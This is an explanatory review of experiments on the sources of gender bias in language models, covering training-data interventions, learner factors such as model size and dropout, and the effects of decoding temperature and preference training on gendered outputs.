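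The model trained on the original corpus picked up bias early, while its grasp of grammar and everyday facts improved more gradually. A second corpus added a gender-swapped copy of every sentence that contained a gendered term, which made it about 59% larger than the original. A control corpus instead added unchanged copies of the same number of randomly chosen sentences.

With the swapped copies, the model learned some aspects of language more slowly but nearly caught up later, and its bias no longer grew steadily. The control slowed learning just as much but reduced bias only a little, so most of the reduction came from balancing the gendered words. Training with four different random seeds gave very similar curves.

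The team needed the control because they compared all models after the same number of training steps. In the normal run, 140,000 steps cover the corpus 20 times. With 59% more text, the same number of steps covers the enlarged corpus fewer than 13 times, so the model trains on each original sentence less often, which alone could have weakened a stereotype.

They also applied the rewriting model of Qian and colleagues to the corpus. It altered 84.9% of the passages, mostly by changing someone's gender, and the language model trained on the rewritten text had less bias than the one trained with swapped copies. Its general performance also improved slightly. The rewriting also changed references to race, which may account for part of the difference in bias because CrowS-Pairs covers race as well as gender.

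### Toxic text

Trhlik and colleagues used the same method to test whether toxic language contributes to bias. Classifiers marked 3.39% of the sentences as toxic or hateful, which is surprisingly high for a corpus with so much material for children. Judging by a sample of 200, most of the marked sentences were labeled correctly.

Deleting the toxic sentences reduced bias considerably and harmed performance slightly. When the same number of ordinary sentences were deleted instead, performance fell equally but bias didn't fall as much. In another run, a large language model rewrote the toxic sentences politely while keeping their meaning, which reduced bias surprisingly little.

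They conclude that toxicity itself drives bias, and suggest that the rewriting may have introduced the large model's own biases. The results also fit the simpler explanation that the content of the toxic sentences was responsible. A polite sentence can express the same stereotype as a rude one, so deletion would help and rewriting mostly wouldn't. The control matched the number of deleted sentences but not their subject or how often they mentioned women and men. The distinction matters less here than the fact that removing about 3% of the sentences changed the model's bias while the objective stayed the same.

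These results need care when applied to current language models, because BERT and its relatives learn to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides instead of predicting only what comes next. Both kinds of model are trained with cross-entropy loss, but *Seq vs Seq* (2025) trained both on the same text and found that those that fill in hidden words chose gender-neutral pronouns much more often. Trhlik and colleagues also say that models like theirs can't stand in for next-token models. The Pythia experiment and *Rewriting History* are important complements because they show a similar effect under next-token prediction. Neither included or needed a control for duplicated text.

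### Tracing bias to particular documents

Researchers can also test which documents a bias depends on, instead of changing pronouns everywhere. Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018) did this for word embeddings, a simpler kind of model, in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*. A word embedding represents each word as a vector, or list of numbers, so that words from similar contexts get similar vectors. GloVe, the method they studied most closely, fits its vectors to counts of how often words occur near each other.

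They measured bias with the Word Embedding Association Test. For each word w, let g(w) be its average similarity to male words minus its average similarity to female words. The effect size is

d = [average g of science words − average g of arts words] / standard deviation of g

A positive d means that science is closer to men and the arts are closer to women. In embeddings trained on 20 years of *New York Times* articles, d was 1.14.

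Retraining without each article in turn would have taken far too long, so the team estimated each article's effect from the slope and curvature of the loss around the finished embedding. To check these estimates, they deleted sets of articles and retrained. The estimated and actual changes agreed closely, with an r² of at least 0.985.

Deleting the 0.07% of articles that contributed most to the bias reversed it. The team also deleted the 10,000 most influential articles, less than 1% of the corpus, and trained word2vec, another embedding method, on the rest. The effect size of the bias in word2vec fell from 1.35 to 0.11, even though the team had picked the articles for their effect on GloVe. Across all the experiments, deleting chosen sets of articles changed the bias significantly in 38 of 40 cases, compared with only 2 of 36 for the random sets deleted as a control.

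Most of the influential articles were unsurprising. Those that increased the bias included obituaries of male scientists and a list of new members of an academy of sciences, nearly all of them men. Those that reduced it included an article about the obstacles facing women in astronomy. But some of the most influential articles contained none of the test's science or arts words, only related ones, so a search for sentences that mention "she" and "science" together would miss them.

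The figures are dramatic partly because of a weakness in the test. Brunet and colleagues noticed that many influential articles contained "astronomy" or "hers", which were among the rarest words in the test. A rare word's vector depends on few sentences, so deleting a handful of articles can change it a lot, and the test weights rare and common words equally. The experiment is good evidence that the text causes the association, but it doesn't show that developers could remove most gender stereotypes by deleting 1% of a corpus.

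### A corpus with no associations left

In the opposite experiment, researchers destroy every association in the text, train an embedding on the result, and test it for bias. If the embedding still links words to men or women, something other than the text's associations must be responsible.

In *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023) randomly shuffled about 1.7 billion words of English Wikipedia. This kept each word's frequency the same but removed associations between words, such as "nurse" and "she". They repeated the shuffle five times and trained GloVe and word2vec on the results. The usual measure, which compares a word's similarity to female and male words, still showed gender bias. Common words appeared masculine with both methods, and rare words appeared feminine on average with GloVe.

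The measured bias followed how common a word was, regardless of what it meant, so this result does not prove that the learner creates gender bias. "He" occurs 11.8 million times in this corpus and "she" only 3.5 million, so a measure affected by frequency can rate a word as masculine just because it is about as common as "he". The team also calculated a bias score directly from the counts of neighbouring words, without an embedding. In the shuffled text, this score had no clear relation to frequency, although it leaned slightly towards men throughout.

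In a companion study, *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* (2022), Valentini, Sosa and colleagues found that the main differences between word vectors reflected word frequency, even after training on shuffled text. In all 78 combinations of settings they tried, the similarity between two words' vectors depended on how common the words were. They also deleted sentences containing "he" from unshuffled Wikipedia until "he" was rarer than "she". With GloVe, "war" and "battle" could then appear more feminine than "hostess", and "lioness" more masculine than "wrestler".

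The learner contributes by storing word frequency in the vectors during training, and the metric contributes by wrongly counting that frequency as a gender association. Valentini and colleagues blame the metric. Neither study shows a learner creating a stereotype, because a stereotype would have to depend on what the words mean. Both do show that a bias score above zero doesn't prove that a stereotype exists. The same caution applies to the test that Brunet and colleagues used, since it relies on the same kind of similarity, but their random deletions make it unlikely that frequency explains their whole result.

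A next-token model trained on the shuffled text would behave differently from an embedding. Since no word would help predict the next one, the model's loss would be lowest if it gave "he" about 3.4 times the probability of "she" in every context, including after "nurse" and "carpenter". This would be a male default without any occupational stereotype, and it would exactly reflect the corpus.

### A language without gendered pronouns

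Basque has neither grammatical gender nor gendered pronouns, so Basque text gives a model fewer explicit signals of gender than English text does. *Colombian Waitresses y Jueces canadienses* (Forcada Rodríguez, Perez-de-Viñaspre and colleagues, 2025) used this difference as a natural experiment, comparing Llama 2 7B, whose corpus was nearly 90% English, with Latxa, a version of the same model further pretrained on Basque.

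They asked both models in English to suggest jobs for a friend who had just lost one, and varied the friend's pronouns. They expected Latxa to link jobs with gender less strongly than Llama 2, but it often suggested work as a waitress or cleaner for "she" and as a manager or engineer for "he". On their two measures of distance from an even split, Latxa scored up to four times as high as Llama 2.

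The result is only weak evidence against the idea that stereotypes depend on gendered text, for reasons the team partly gives. Latxa began as a model trained mainly on English, and all its prompts were in English. Cross-entropy loss only corrects predictions that come up in the text, so training on Basque would have done little to change what the model had learned about "she" and "nurse". Basque writers can also convey stereotypes through names and words for women and men.

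The experiment also lacked a control. A version of Llama 2 with the same amount of further training on another language would have shown whether the difference came from Basque or from more training on any new material. To test the original idea properly, researchers would have to train a model on Basque from scratch and prompt it in Basque.

### Bias that remains after balancing

Experiments with balanced text usually reduce bias without eliminating it. Attributing the remaining bias to the objective would be partly right if the corpus were perfectly balanced. Suppose a program swaps every gendered word in every document and keeps both versions, so that each text is as common as its swapped counterpart. The swap doesn't change a context without gendered words, so "she" and "he" must follow it equally often, even if it mentions both nursing and knitting. The loss would be lowest when the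 model gives the two words equal probabilities, so any remaining preference would have to come from the learner.

Real corpora fall short of this, so the data could still be a cause. Many programs swap gendered words one sentence at a time. In "The nurse sat down. She was tired", only the second sentence contains a gendered word. If the program inserts the swapped copy directly after the original, the text becomes "The nurse sat down. She was tired. He was tired", and the first pronoun after "nurse" is still "she".

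Swapping pronouns also leaves in place the indirect links to gender through names, hobbies and adjectives. *Guilt by Association* (2026) tested how such links affect models' guesses by describing a scene to nine models and asking for a person's likely gender. When the scene contained something associated with women that the person had nothing to do with, female answers rose from 14.2% to 34.8%. Averaged over male- and female-associated things, the shift was 73% as large as when the person was directly involved.

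A late intervention such as Pythia's leaves in place what the model learned earlier. The test may also measure something other than gender, such as racial stereotypes in CrowS-Pairs or word frequency in embeddings.

If researchers ruled out all of these, the remaining bias would point to the learner, which includes the model's size and length of training as well as the objective.

### Why an even split can't reveal exaggeration

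The two most common interventions also can't distinguish a model that copies the gender rates in its text exactly from one that exaggerates whichever gender is in the majority. If the text contains "he" and "she" equally often, there is no majority to exaggerate, so both models should give each pronoun 50%. If every pronoun is feminine, as after Pythia's swap, both should use feminine pronouns nearly 100% of the time, because exaggeration can't raise the rate any further.

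Intermediate ratios can show whether a model copies or exaggerates a skew in its training data. Researchers could train the same model on versions of a corpus in which "she" follows sentences about nurses 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time, then measure how often the model predicts "she". Rates that match the corpus would indicate copying, and higher rates would indicate exaggeration. The pronoun experiments described here show which way a model's predictions shift when the text changes, but they don't measure those predictions at a series of known ratios.

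*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) comes closer, because it starts from text that is still skewed. It repeatedly trained language models on synthetic text and compared how well they predicted biographies of women and men in the same profession. If each round copied its text exactly, the gaps between women and men should stay roughly constant apart from random drift. For chiropractors, the gap in average penalty grew from 0.42 to 0.49 over five rounds, and the models predicted women's biographies less well. For dietitians, it grew from 0.50 to 0.57, and they predicted men's less well. But for DJs, the gap shrank from 0.08 to 0.03.

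Slight exaggeration in every round would produce the growth seen for chiropractors and dietitians. However, each round includes generating text as well as learning from it. If the decoding rule discards unlikely words, the new text will be more skewed than the model's own probabilities, and a model that learned to reproduce that text perfectly would still drift further from the original corpus.

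## Experiments that keep the data and change the learner

If the training corpus alone determined a model's stereotypes, models trained on the same text would all have the same ones. Researchers can test this by keeping the text fixed and changing something about the learner. Most of these experiments vary the random seed, the size of the model, the length of training or the settings that limit overfitting. They leave the learning objective unchanged, so it can't explain differences between the resulting models.

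### The same text with different random numbers

Training begins with random parameter values, which depend on a number called the seed. Tang and Jiang (2022), in *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models*, compared five training runs of BERT that differed only in their seeds. For each of 923 professions, they hid the first word of a sentence such as "She is a nurse" and divided the model's probability for "he" by its probability for "she". They averaged these ratios over the later part of training and correlated the averages between each pair of runs. The correlation was typically about 0.60 and was above 0.40 for every pair.

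The same text and training method therefore produced noticeably different stereotypes for individual professions. If each score combines a part common to all runs with an independent part specific to one run, a correlation of 0.60 would mean that 40% of the variation between professions was specific to the run.

The ratio may exaggerate the disagreement. If "he" rises from 98% to 99% of the two pronouns, the ratio jumps from 49 to 99, but a rise from 50% to 51% only moves it from 1 to 1.04. A few extreme professions could therefore strongly affect the correlation.

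The scores also kept changing within a single run. RoBERTa's loss levelled off well before the halfway point of training, but during the second half, the standard deviation of a profession's ratio was still between 21% and 95% of its average. Common professions were about as unstable as rare ones.

Such changes barely affect the total loss, because pronouns after occupations are a tiny part of any corpus. Random differences should strengthen some stereotypes and weaken others, largely cancelling out over many runs, so chance can't explain a consistent exaggeration. But these differences make it risky to draw conclusions from comparing just two models.

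BERT and RoBERTa both learn by filling in hidden words. The best evidence on next-token prediction comes from *PolyPythias*, in which van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained small Pythia models with ten seeds at each of five sizes. Scores on gender tests varied widely between these runs too. The team doubts that the models' biases really differed that much and suspects that the tests are unreliable, because some are small or contain poor questions. The same doubt applies to Tang and Jiang's results, which depend on one type of sentence.

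### How stereotypes develop during training

The runs in *PolyPythias* were more consistent in when gender bias appeared. Between the 100th and the 1,000th of 143,000 training steps, the models learned grammatical gender agreement and suddenly began to favour male words. The team cites earlier findings that language models first rely on word frequency and gradually make more use of context. If "he" is more common than "she" in the corpus, the early male default could simply reflect that overall ratio, as it would in a model trained on shuffled text.

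In *The Birth of Bias*, van der Wal, Jumelet and colleagues (2022) followed a much smaller next-word model in more detail. It was an LSTM, an older kind of network that processes text one word at a time, trained on 40 passes through about 90 million words of Wikipedia. The team repeated the training with three random seeds and examined the vectors the model used to represent words. They describe three phases.

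| Phase | Period | What happened to gender in the word vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Formation | First 30% of the first pass | No fixed location; an occupation's bias depended mainly on how common the word was |
| Consolidation | Until about the third pass | One number in each vector came to hold most of the information; correlation with labour statistics rose to about 0.4 |
| Specialisation | From about the third pass | The information became more concentrated; the correlation stayed at about 0.4 |

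Common words acquired their stereotypes earlier, which fits the calculation that common occupations move sooner than rare ones. "Nurse", which occurs 783 times in the corpus, became associated with women sooner than "receptionist", which occurs 66 times. But "nurse" was also more strongly associated with female words in the text, so frequency may not be the whole explanation.

To see how the model treated occupations in context, the team measured whether its representation of a sentence about, for example, a janitor playing the guitar was closer to that of the same sentence about a man or about a woman. The average bias on this test reached about 0.3 during the first pass and stayed near that level through 39 more passes over the same text. But bias in the word vectors kept rising and levelled off only in the last 20 passes. Neither measure is on the same scale as the corpus rates, so the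 study can't show whether the model ended up above or below them.

The model also stored masculine and feminine information differently. The most important number in the vector mainly distinguished feminine words from all others, while masculine information was spread across the remaining numbers. Van der Wal and colleagues connect this with earlier evidence that language models treat masculine as the default and predict feminine words only when the context gives a reason to.

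They tested whether the vectors caused the bias by repeatedly removing the directions that separated masculine from feminine words. Doing this at the end of training reduced the bias on the sentence test to just above 0.01, but it was much less effective after the first pass, when gender was less concentrated. A single removal weakened the female associations of occupations but strengthened the male ones.

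### Larger models

In *Fewer Errors, but More Stereotypes?*, Tal, Magar and Schwartz (2022) compared different sizes of RoBERTa, DeBERTa and T5, which all learn by reconstructing hidden text. They tested RoBERTa and T5 by hiding the pronoun in sentences such as "She worked as a nurse", and the larger models in both families had higher average bias scores.

In a second test, Tal and colleagues asked the models whom a pronoun referred to in sentences such as "The engineer informed the client that she would need more time". Each sentence had a twin that differed only in the pronoun, and the correct answer was the same for both. They counted a gender error when a model answered the two differently, and called the error stereotypical if the model failed on the sentence that conflicted with the stereotype, such as the one with a female engineer.

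Larger models made fewer errors overall and fewer gender errors, but a greater share of their remaining errors was stereotypical.

| Model | Stereotypical errors (share of all errors) | Anti-stereotypical errors (share of all errors) |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, smallest | 17% | 3% |
| DeBERTa, largest | 41% | 0% |
| RoBERTa, smaller | 11% | 6% |
| RoBERTa, larger | 21% | 1% |
| T5, smallest | 9% | 7% |
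| T5, largest | 16% | 1% |

Tal and colleagues conclude that larger models behave in a more biased way, but the share of errors that are stereotypical doesn't establish this alone. If a small model made 200 errors and a large one made 60, shares of 17% and 41% would mean 34 and about 25 stereotypical errors. The large model would then follow the stereotype less often, but its other errors would have fallen even more. The sentence-completion results are better evidence of a stronger association.

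Other studies of model size disagree. *StereoSet* (2020) found that larger versions of the same model, trained on the same text, had higher stereotype scores. Larger Pythia models had more bias on one test and less on another. *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models* (Webster, Wang and colleagues, 2020) tested four sizes of BERT and found no systematic trend. It also compared two sizes of ALBERT, a related model, on a pronoun task. Both were 92% accurate, but the correlation between women's share of a profession and the model's tendency to link that profession to "she" was 0.28 in one and 0.50 in the other.

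Even if measured bias increased consistently with model size, that wouldn't show that large models amplify their data, because these studies don't compare the models' gender rates with those in the corpus. Suppose "she" follows some occupation 80% of the time in the text, and a small model gives it 65% while a large one gives it 78%. The large model would look more biased on any test that treats an even split as ideal, but it would be matching the corpus more closely.

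### A controlled study with image classifiers

Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) avoid this problem in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, the fullest study of amplification, by building a known skew into the data. They trained image classifiers to sort pictures into two classes. They inverted some of the pictures, a change that is easy to detect, and controlled how often inverted pictures belonged to each class. In one setting, 80% of the inverted pictures belonged to the negative class, and they checked whether the classifiers assigned more than 80% to that class. They usually averaged over 20 trained networks, so a single unusual run had little influence.

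The classifiers showed no amplification when the data were balanced or when inversion completely determined the class on the simpler set of pictures. Between those extremes, they consistently amplified the skew, generally more as it grew. The pronoun-swapping experiments lack this kind of test at intermediate ratios.

Amplification was high in networks with very little capacity, lowest at medium capacity and higher again in the largest networks. Hall and colleagues suggest that a small network relies on inversion because it is the easiest clue, while a large one can use it as an extra clue to become more confident. Beyond a certain point, more training data reduced amplification, but networks trained on very little data also showed less of it, perhaps because they hadn't learned the skew.

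Amplification was strongest early in training, when the networks relied on whether the picture was inverted and mostly ignored its contents. It declined as they learned to recognise the contents, then rose slightly near the end. When the researchers swapped the tasks, so that the network had to detect inversion and the contents were the misleading clue, the networks reduced the skew early in training. The loss was cross-entropy in both cases, so the effect on the skew also depended on the relative difficulty of the clues.

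The size of these effects doesn't carry over to language models, because Hall and colleagues counted each classifier's single best answer. A classifier that used only inversion could turn an 80% skew in the data into a 100% skew in its answers while its probabilities stayed at 80%.

The early reliance on an easy clue may well carry over to language models. In a story about a male nurse, a partly trained model might rely on the word "nurse" and miss his name several sentences earlier. The increase in the largest networks is less likely to carry over, because those networks were trained on a small set of pictures 500 times over, whereas language models are trained on most of their text about once. Hall and colleagues say that language modelling needs separate study.

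### Dropout

Dropout is a form of regularisation that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so that the network can't depend too much on any one connection. Webster and colleagues reasoned that it might also weaken the word associations that carry gender stereotypes. They continued training BERT and ALBERT with more dropout, then measured the correlation between the models' use of gender and labour statistics across professions, where zero would mean no correlation.

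| Model and task | Correlation before | Correlation after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, pronouns | 0.37 | 0.10 | 93% | 88% |
| BERT, sentence similarity | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| ALBERT, pronouns | 0.50 | 0.21 | 92% | 91% |
| ALBERT, sentence similarity | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

(For sentence similarity, accuracy is the correlation with human ratings.)

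The effect on pronouns was large, and the researchers hadn't given the training program any information about gender. But neither model improved on a task that involved identifying people's professions from their biographies, and ALBERT scored slightly worse on a test of which words it associated with men's and women's names.

The comparison also changed more than dropout, because the models with more dropout were trained further on Wikipedia and the original models were not. Pythia showed that text seen late in training can strongly influence a model. The researchers also tried several dropout levels and reported the one with the lowest correlations, which may have made the effect look larger. The results suggest that regularisation can change how much a model relies on gender, but they don't show that the original models had exaggerated the associations in their corpus.

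### Compression and distillation

Developers often compress a model to make it cheaper to run. Quantisation stores each parameter with less precision, pruning removes parts of the network, and distillation trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Distillation is the most relevant to the learning objective because the smaller model learns partly or wholly from the larger model's probabilities instead of only from the training text.

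Evidence on distillation and gender is limited and mixed. *An investigation of structures responsible for gender bias in BERT and DistilBERT* (Leteno, 2024) found that bias was spread more evenly across the distilled model's attention heads, the components that relate words to one another, but this finding concerns the location of bias rather than its strength. *On the social bias of speech self-supervised models* (2024) found that distillation generally increased gender bias in speech models while reducing age bias. According to *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), an earlier study by Gonçalves and Strubell found that distillation significantly reduced social bias in text models but made them less effective.

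In the latter paper's own experiments, quantisation increased stereotyping. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026) reports a similar pattern across several kinds of social bias, with stereotyped answers becoming more common as compression became harsher. The models also became less likely to answer "unknown" when a question didn't give enough information. Both results show that a model's stereotypes can change without new training data, but they don't show what the original objective did, because quantisation happens after a model has learned from its text. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) still describes the overall effect of compression on bias as an open question.

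### Adding a gender penalty to the loss

Bordia and Bowman (2019), in *Identifying and Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models*, changed the objective itself. They trained LSTMs to predict the next word and added a penalty for gender information in the word vectors:

L = cross-entropy loss + λ‖NB‖²

N contains the vectors of words that should be neutral. B contains the main directions in which the vectors of pairs such as "man" and "woman" differ. The product NB measures how far each neutral word lies along those directions, and ‖NB‖² is the sum of the squares of these measurements. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty, and at λ = 0 the objective is ordinary next-word prediction.

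Bordia and Bowman compared the models' output with the training text. For each word, they calculated how much more often it appeared near female words than near male ones, first in the corpus and then in a million words of generated text. They fitted a line relating the two sets of scores. Its slope would be 1 if the model copied the associations exactly. They also measured perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average loss, so lower values mean better predictions.

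| Corpus | Slope without penalty | Lowest slope | Perplexity without penalty | Perplexity at lowest slope | Highest perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | 0.40 | 0.31 (λ = 0.01) | 62.56 | 62.83 | 63.36 (λ = 0.8) |
| WikiText-2 | 0.29 | 0.20 (λ = 0.01) | 67.67 | 67.78 | 69.56 (λ = 1) |
| CNN/Daily Mail | 0.22 | 0.14 (λ = 0.5) | 118.01 | 116.19 | 121.00 (λ = 0.8) |

These slopes count gendered words within ten words on either side. Even without the penalty, they are far below 1, which is evidence against the idea that next-word prediction generally exaggerates gender associations. But they probably overstate how much the model weakens the associations, because counts for uncommon words are noisy, and noise in the corpus scores would flatten the line even if a model copied the text perfectly. The average strength of the associations, ignoring their direction, fell less, from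 0.83 to 0.74 for Penn Treebank and from 0.72 to 0.51 for CNN/Daily Mail. Some words became more gendered, such as "crying", which went from 0.28 in the CNN/Daily Mail text to 0.70 in the model's output. Bordia and Bowman describe their evidence on amplification as mixed.

A small penalty weakened the associations and barely raised the loss. For WikiText-2, the slope fell by almost a third while the average loss rose by about 0.002 nats per word. Larger penalties stopped helping. The slope for Penn Treebank rose to 0.45 at λ = 0.8, higher than without any penalty, and the researchers describe the models as unstable beyond the best setting. Perplexity rose by less than 3% in all of these results. The researchers report that it rose much more when they penalised the vectors for both the input and output words, but they give no figures for that version.

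The penalty shows that changing the objective can weaken gender associations when the corpus stays the same, but it doesn't show that the original objective had strengthened them. Bordia and Bowman also warn that other parts of the network could still learn the associations, and that their measure may miss some forms of bias.

### Comparing objectives on the same corpus

*Seq vs Seq* comes closest to directly comparing standard objectives. It trained pairs of models with 17 million to 1 billion parameters. The two models in each pair had the same size, training text and schedule, but one predicted the next token and the other filled in hidden tokens. The models then chose a masculine, feminine or neutral pronoun in sentences about occupations. The stereotypical choice was masculine in half of the sentences and feminine in the other half.

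Both kinds of model leaned towards masculine pronouns. The next-token models leaned slightly more and chose far fewer neutral pronouns. Larger next-token models chose fewer masculine pronouns than smaller ones.

The researchers attribute the difference in neutral pronouns to the objective, but the paired models also differed in context, since only those that fill in hidden tokens can use the words that follow. Both kinds train with cross-entropy loss, so in theory each should match the corpus rates for the context it has. The researchers also scored them differently, having one kind fill in the missing pronoun and comparing the probabilities of whole sentences for the other. For both, they counted only the more probable pronoun, which can make a slight preference look strong.

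The researchers turned to this simple task because the smaller models struggled to work out whom a pronoun referred to. On the sentences that conflict with stereotypes, the 400-million-parameter next-token model was right 53% of the time, close to chance, while its counterpart reached 69%. Neither test compared the models' gender rates with those in the shared corpus.

Zhou, Camacho-Collados and Bollegala (2023), in *A Predictive Factor Analysis of Social Biases and Task-Performance*, looked for the objective's influence across 39 existing models that fill in hidden words. They name training objectives and tokenization as important factors that earlier work often neglected. But the models also differed in size, corpus and language, so the analysis can't isolate the objective's effect as a controlled experiment could.

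Nobody appears to have published a large-scale experiment that uses different objectives to train models on the same corpus and compares the models' gender stereotypes with those in the corpus. Such an experiment would need several seeds for each objective, since a single pair of models could differ by chance.

Diffusion language models offer another alternative to next-token prediction. They learn to reconstruct hidden tokens, and they write by gradually filling in a blank text, not necessarily from left to right. *Who Gets Unmasked?* (Che, Haque and colleagues, 2026) studied two of them, LLaDA (8 billion parameters) and Dream (7 billion). Before the models wrote anything, their probabilities for a character's gender closely followed American labour statistics, with rank correlations of 0.80 and 0.76 across 60 occupations. A different objective therefore hadn't prevented the stereotypes,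 but the comparison isn't clean, because Dream started out as a next-token model and the study didn't train a next-token model on the same text. The study also found that common rules for filling in the blanks made the gender differences between occupations larger than the models' probabilities implied.

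## What word selection and post-training do to gender rates

Decoding can also widen the gaps in gender rates between occupations in next-token models, even if the model's probabilities match its training corpus exactly. Post-training then trains the model further, with its own text and objectives. Most people use post-trained models, so they may learn little about pretraining from the gender rates they see.

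### How a faithful model becomes a skewed writer

Most systems have a temperature setting, T, which divides every token's score before the program converts the scores into probabilities. At T = 1, the probabilities stay as the model learned them. Lower values favour the tokens that were already likely. With only two pronouns to choose from, the effect is

new odds = (old odds)^(1/T)

A model that perfectly matches its corpus might give "she" a probability of 70% and "he" 30%, or odds of 2.33 to 1. Sampling at a temperature of 0.7 raises the odds to 3.36 to 1, so the model writes "she" 77% of the time. A temperature of 0.5 squares the original odds, which raises the rate to 84%. Always choosing the most likely word raises it to 100%.

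| Model's probability of "she" | Written at T = 0.7 | Written at T = 0.5 | Likeliest word only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12% | 6% | 0% |
| 55% | 57% | 60% | 100% |
| 70% | 77% | 84% | 100% |
| 95% | 99% | 99.7% | 100% |

Always choosing the likeliest word amplifies whichever gender is more probable for an occupation, rather than defaulting to male. The distortion is greatest for nearly balanced occupations. For example, a job that is 55% female in the model's probabilities becomes entirely female in its writing.

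Other rules discard unlikely tokens. Top-p sampling with p = 0.9 keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 90%. If the two pronouns were the only candidates, this would leave a 70–30 split unchanged but turn a 95–5 split into 100–0. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of tokens, such as the 40 most likely, and doesn't change the ratio of "she" to "he" as long as both are among them.

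Stories often reveal a character's gender through a name. Lowering the temperature can then favour the less likely gender, because it shifts probability toward the likeliest tokens, which may be names of that gender. Suppose a model gives six women's names a probability of 10% each and two men's names 20% each. It would write about a woman 60% of the time at T = 1 but only 43% of the time at T = 0.5, and always about a man if it took the likeliest name.

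### Measured effects of decoding

In OLMo 7B, the decoding rule seemed to have little effect on women's share of the texts. Thaler and colleagues compared plain sampling at a temperature of 1 with top-k sampling (k = 40), top-p sampling (p = 0.9) and sampling at a temperature of 0.7. In each of the three versions of the model, the decoding rule and the type of prompt together explained less than 3% of the variation in women's share.

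Some sharpening could have occurred without showing up in that figure. If a lower temperature moves one occupation from 80% to 88% women and another from 20% to 12%, the average stays at 50%. The regression, as the researchers describe it, tests for a shift in the same direction across all occupations, so it would not detect these opposite shifts.

Even so, decoding probably accounts for only a small part of the gap between Dolma's average majority of about 75% and the base model's 85%. A temperature of 0.7 would raise a 75% majority to 83%, but only one of the four decoding rules used that temperature, so the average would rise by about 2 points. Top-p sampling could add a little more.

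The effect was larger in OLMo 3. Gadhia and colleagues tested four temperatures from 0.2 to 1.0 and found that each increase of one standard deviation (about 0.29) multiplied the odds of a female character by 0.71. This implies that the odds were about 2.6 times as high at the lowest temperature as at the highest. OLMo 3 already chose women for many of these occupations, so sharpening could have raised women's overall share. The analysis doesn't show whether low temperatures also made carpenters male more often.

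### What preference training rewards

Preference training starts from people's or programs' judgements about which of two answers is better. Developers treat these judgements as evidence of a reward, r, that is higher for better answers. They then look for a new model, π, that earns a high average reward without moving too far from the starting model, π₀:

maximise Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln [π(y) / π₀(y)]

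Here y is a possible answer and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) shows how to derive the best possible model. First define

π\*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y) / β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for r and substituting it into the objective turns the whole expression into β ln Z minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from π to π\*. The new model can't affect Z, and the divergence is lowest, at zero, when π equals π\*. The best new model is therefore proportional to the old one times exp(r/β).

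For two answers that differ only in the pronoun, training multiplies the odds of "she" by exp(Δ/β), where Δ is the reward for "she" minus the reward for "he". The table starts from a model that assigns "she" a probability of 70%.

| Reward advantage | "She" with β = 0.1 | "She" with β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 for "he" | 46% | 66% |
| None | 70% | 70% |
| 0.1 for "she" | 86% | 74% |
| 0.2 for "she" | 95% | 78% |

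With β at 0.1, a reward advantage of 0.1 for "she" raises its share from 70% to 86%, and the same advantage for "he" makes "he" the more common pronoun. Raters can have the same effect without meaning to reward a pronoun, if they slightly prefer the kind of story that tends to have a woman in it.

Preference training has no target rate, whereas cross-entropy loss penalises a model for overshooting the rate in its training data. Preference training multiplies the odds of a pronoun by a factor that depends on the reward and on β. As β approaches zero, even a tiny reward advantage pushes the favoured pronoun's probability towards 100%.

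The formula describes the end point of ideal training, which real training may not reach. Developers used direct preference optimisation for OLMo 7B and OLMo 3. This method trains the model directly on the pairs of answers, without a separate step to estimate a reward, but it has the same ideal end point.

### Raters who prefer familiar text

Preference training would amplify existing stereotypes if raters tended to reward whatever was already likely. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that they do. Psychologists have long found that people like familiar and easily processed material, and the paper proposes that this makes raters favour typical answers. It writes the reward as the true quality of an answer plus α ln π₀(y), where α measures how much raters value typicality. Putting this into the formula for the best model gives

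π\*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^γ exp(true quality / β), with γ = 1 + α/β

If two answers are equally good, preference training has the same effect as lowering the temperature to 1/γ. When α equals β, γ is 2, and a 70% chance of "she" becomes 84%. The same bias would also raise a 70% chance of "he" after "carpenter" to 84%.

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5, to measure how typical each answer was in 6,874 pairs that raters had judged equally correct. Raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful, with an α of 0.57 using one model and 0.65 using the other. An answer one standard deviation more typical than the other in its pair had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of being rated more helpful.

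Putting these values directly into the formula overstates their effect on pronouns. With α at 0.57 and β at 0.1, the formula would raise "she" from 70% to more than 99%. But the estimate uses the average probability per token, whereas the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. Changing one pronoun in a 100-token answer barely affects that average, so on the per-token scale the same α would raise "she" from 70% to only about 71%.

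The experiments in *Verbalized Sampling* cover poems, stories, jokes, simulated conversations, factual questions and several other tasks, but none measures gender. The paper therefore suggests a possible cause of amplified gender stereotypes without direct evidence for it. It does show that post-trained models keep much of the base model's diversity. When the researchers asked for five answers with their probabilities instead of a single answer, they recovered about two-thirds of that diversity.

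Post-training can narrow a model's choices much more than raters' taste for typical text would suggest. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) asked models to choose among options that should have been equally likely, and they picked the same one in more than 94% of calls. On some prompts the leading option was ahead by over 14 nats, or odds of more than a million to one. Doubling the temperature would still leave odds of about 1,100 to one. A model that treated gender this way could state correctly that about one in eight American nurses is a man, yet make every nurse it writes about a woman.

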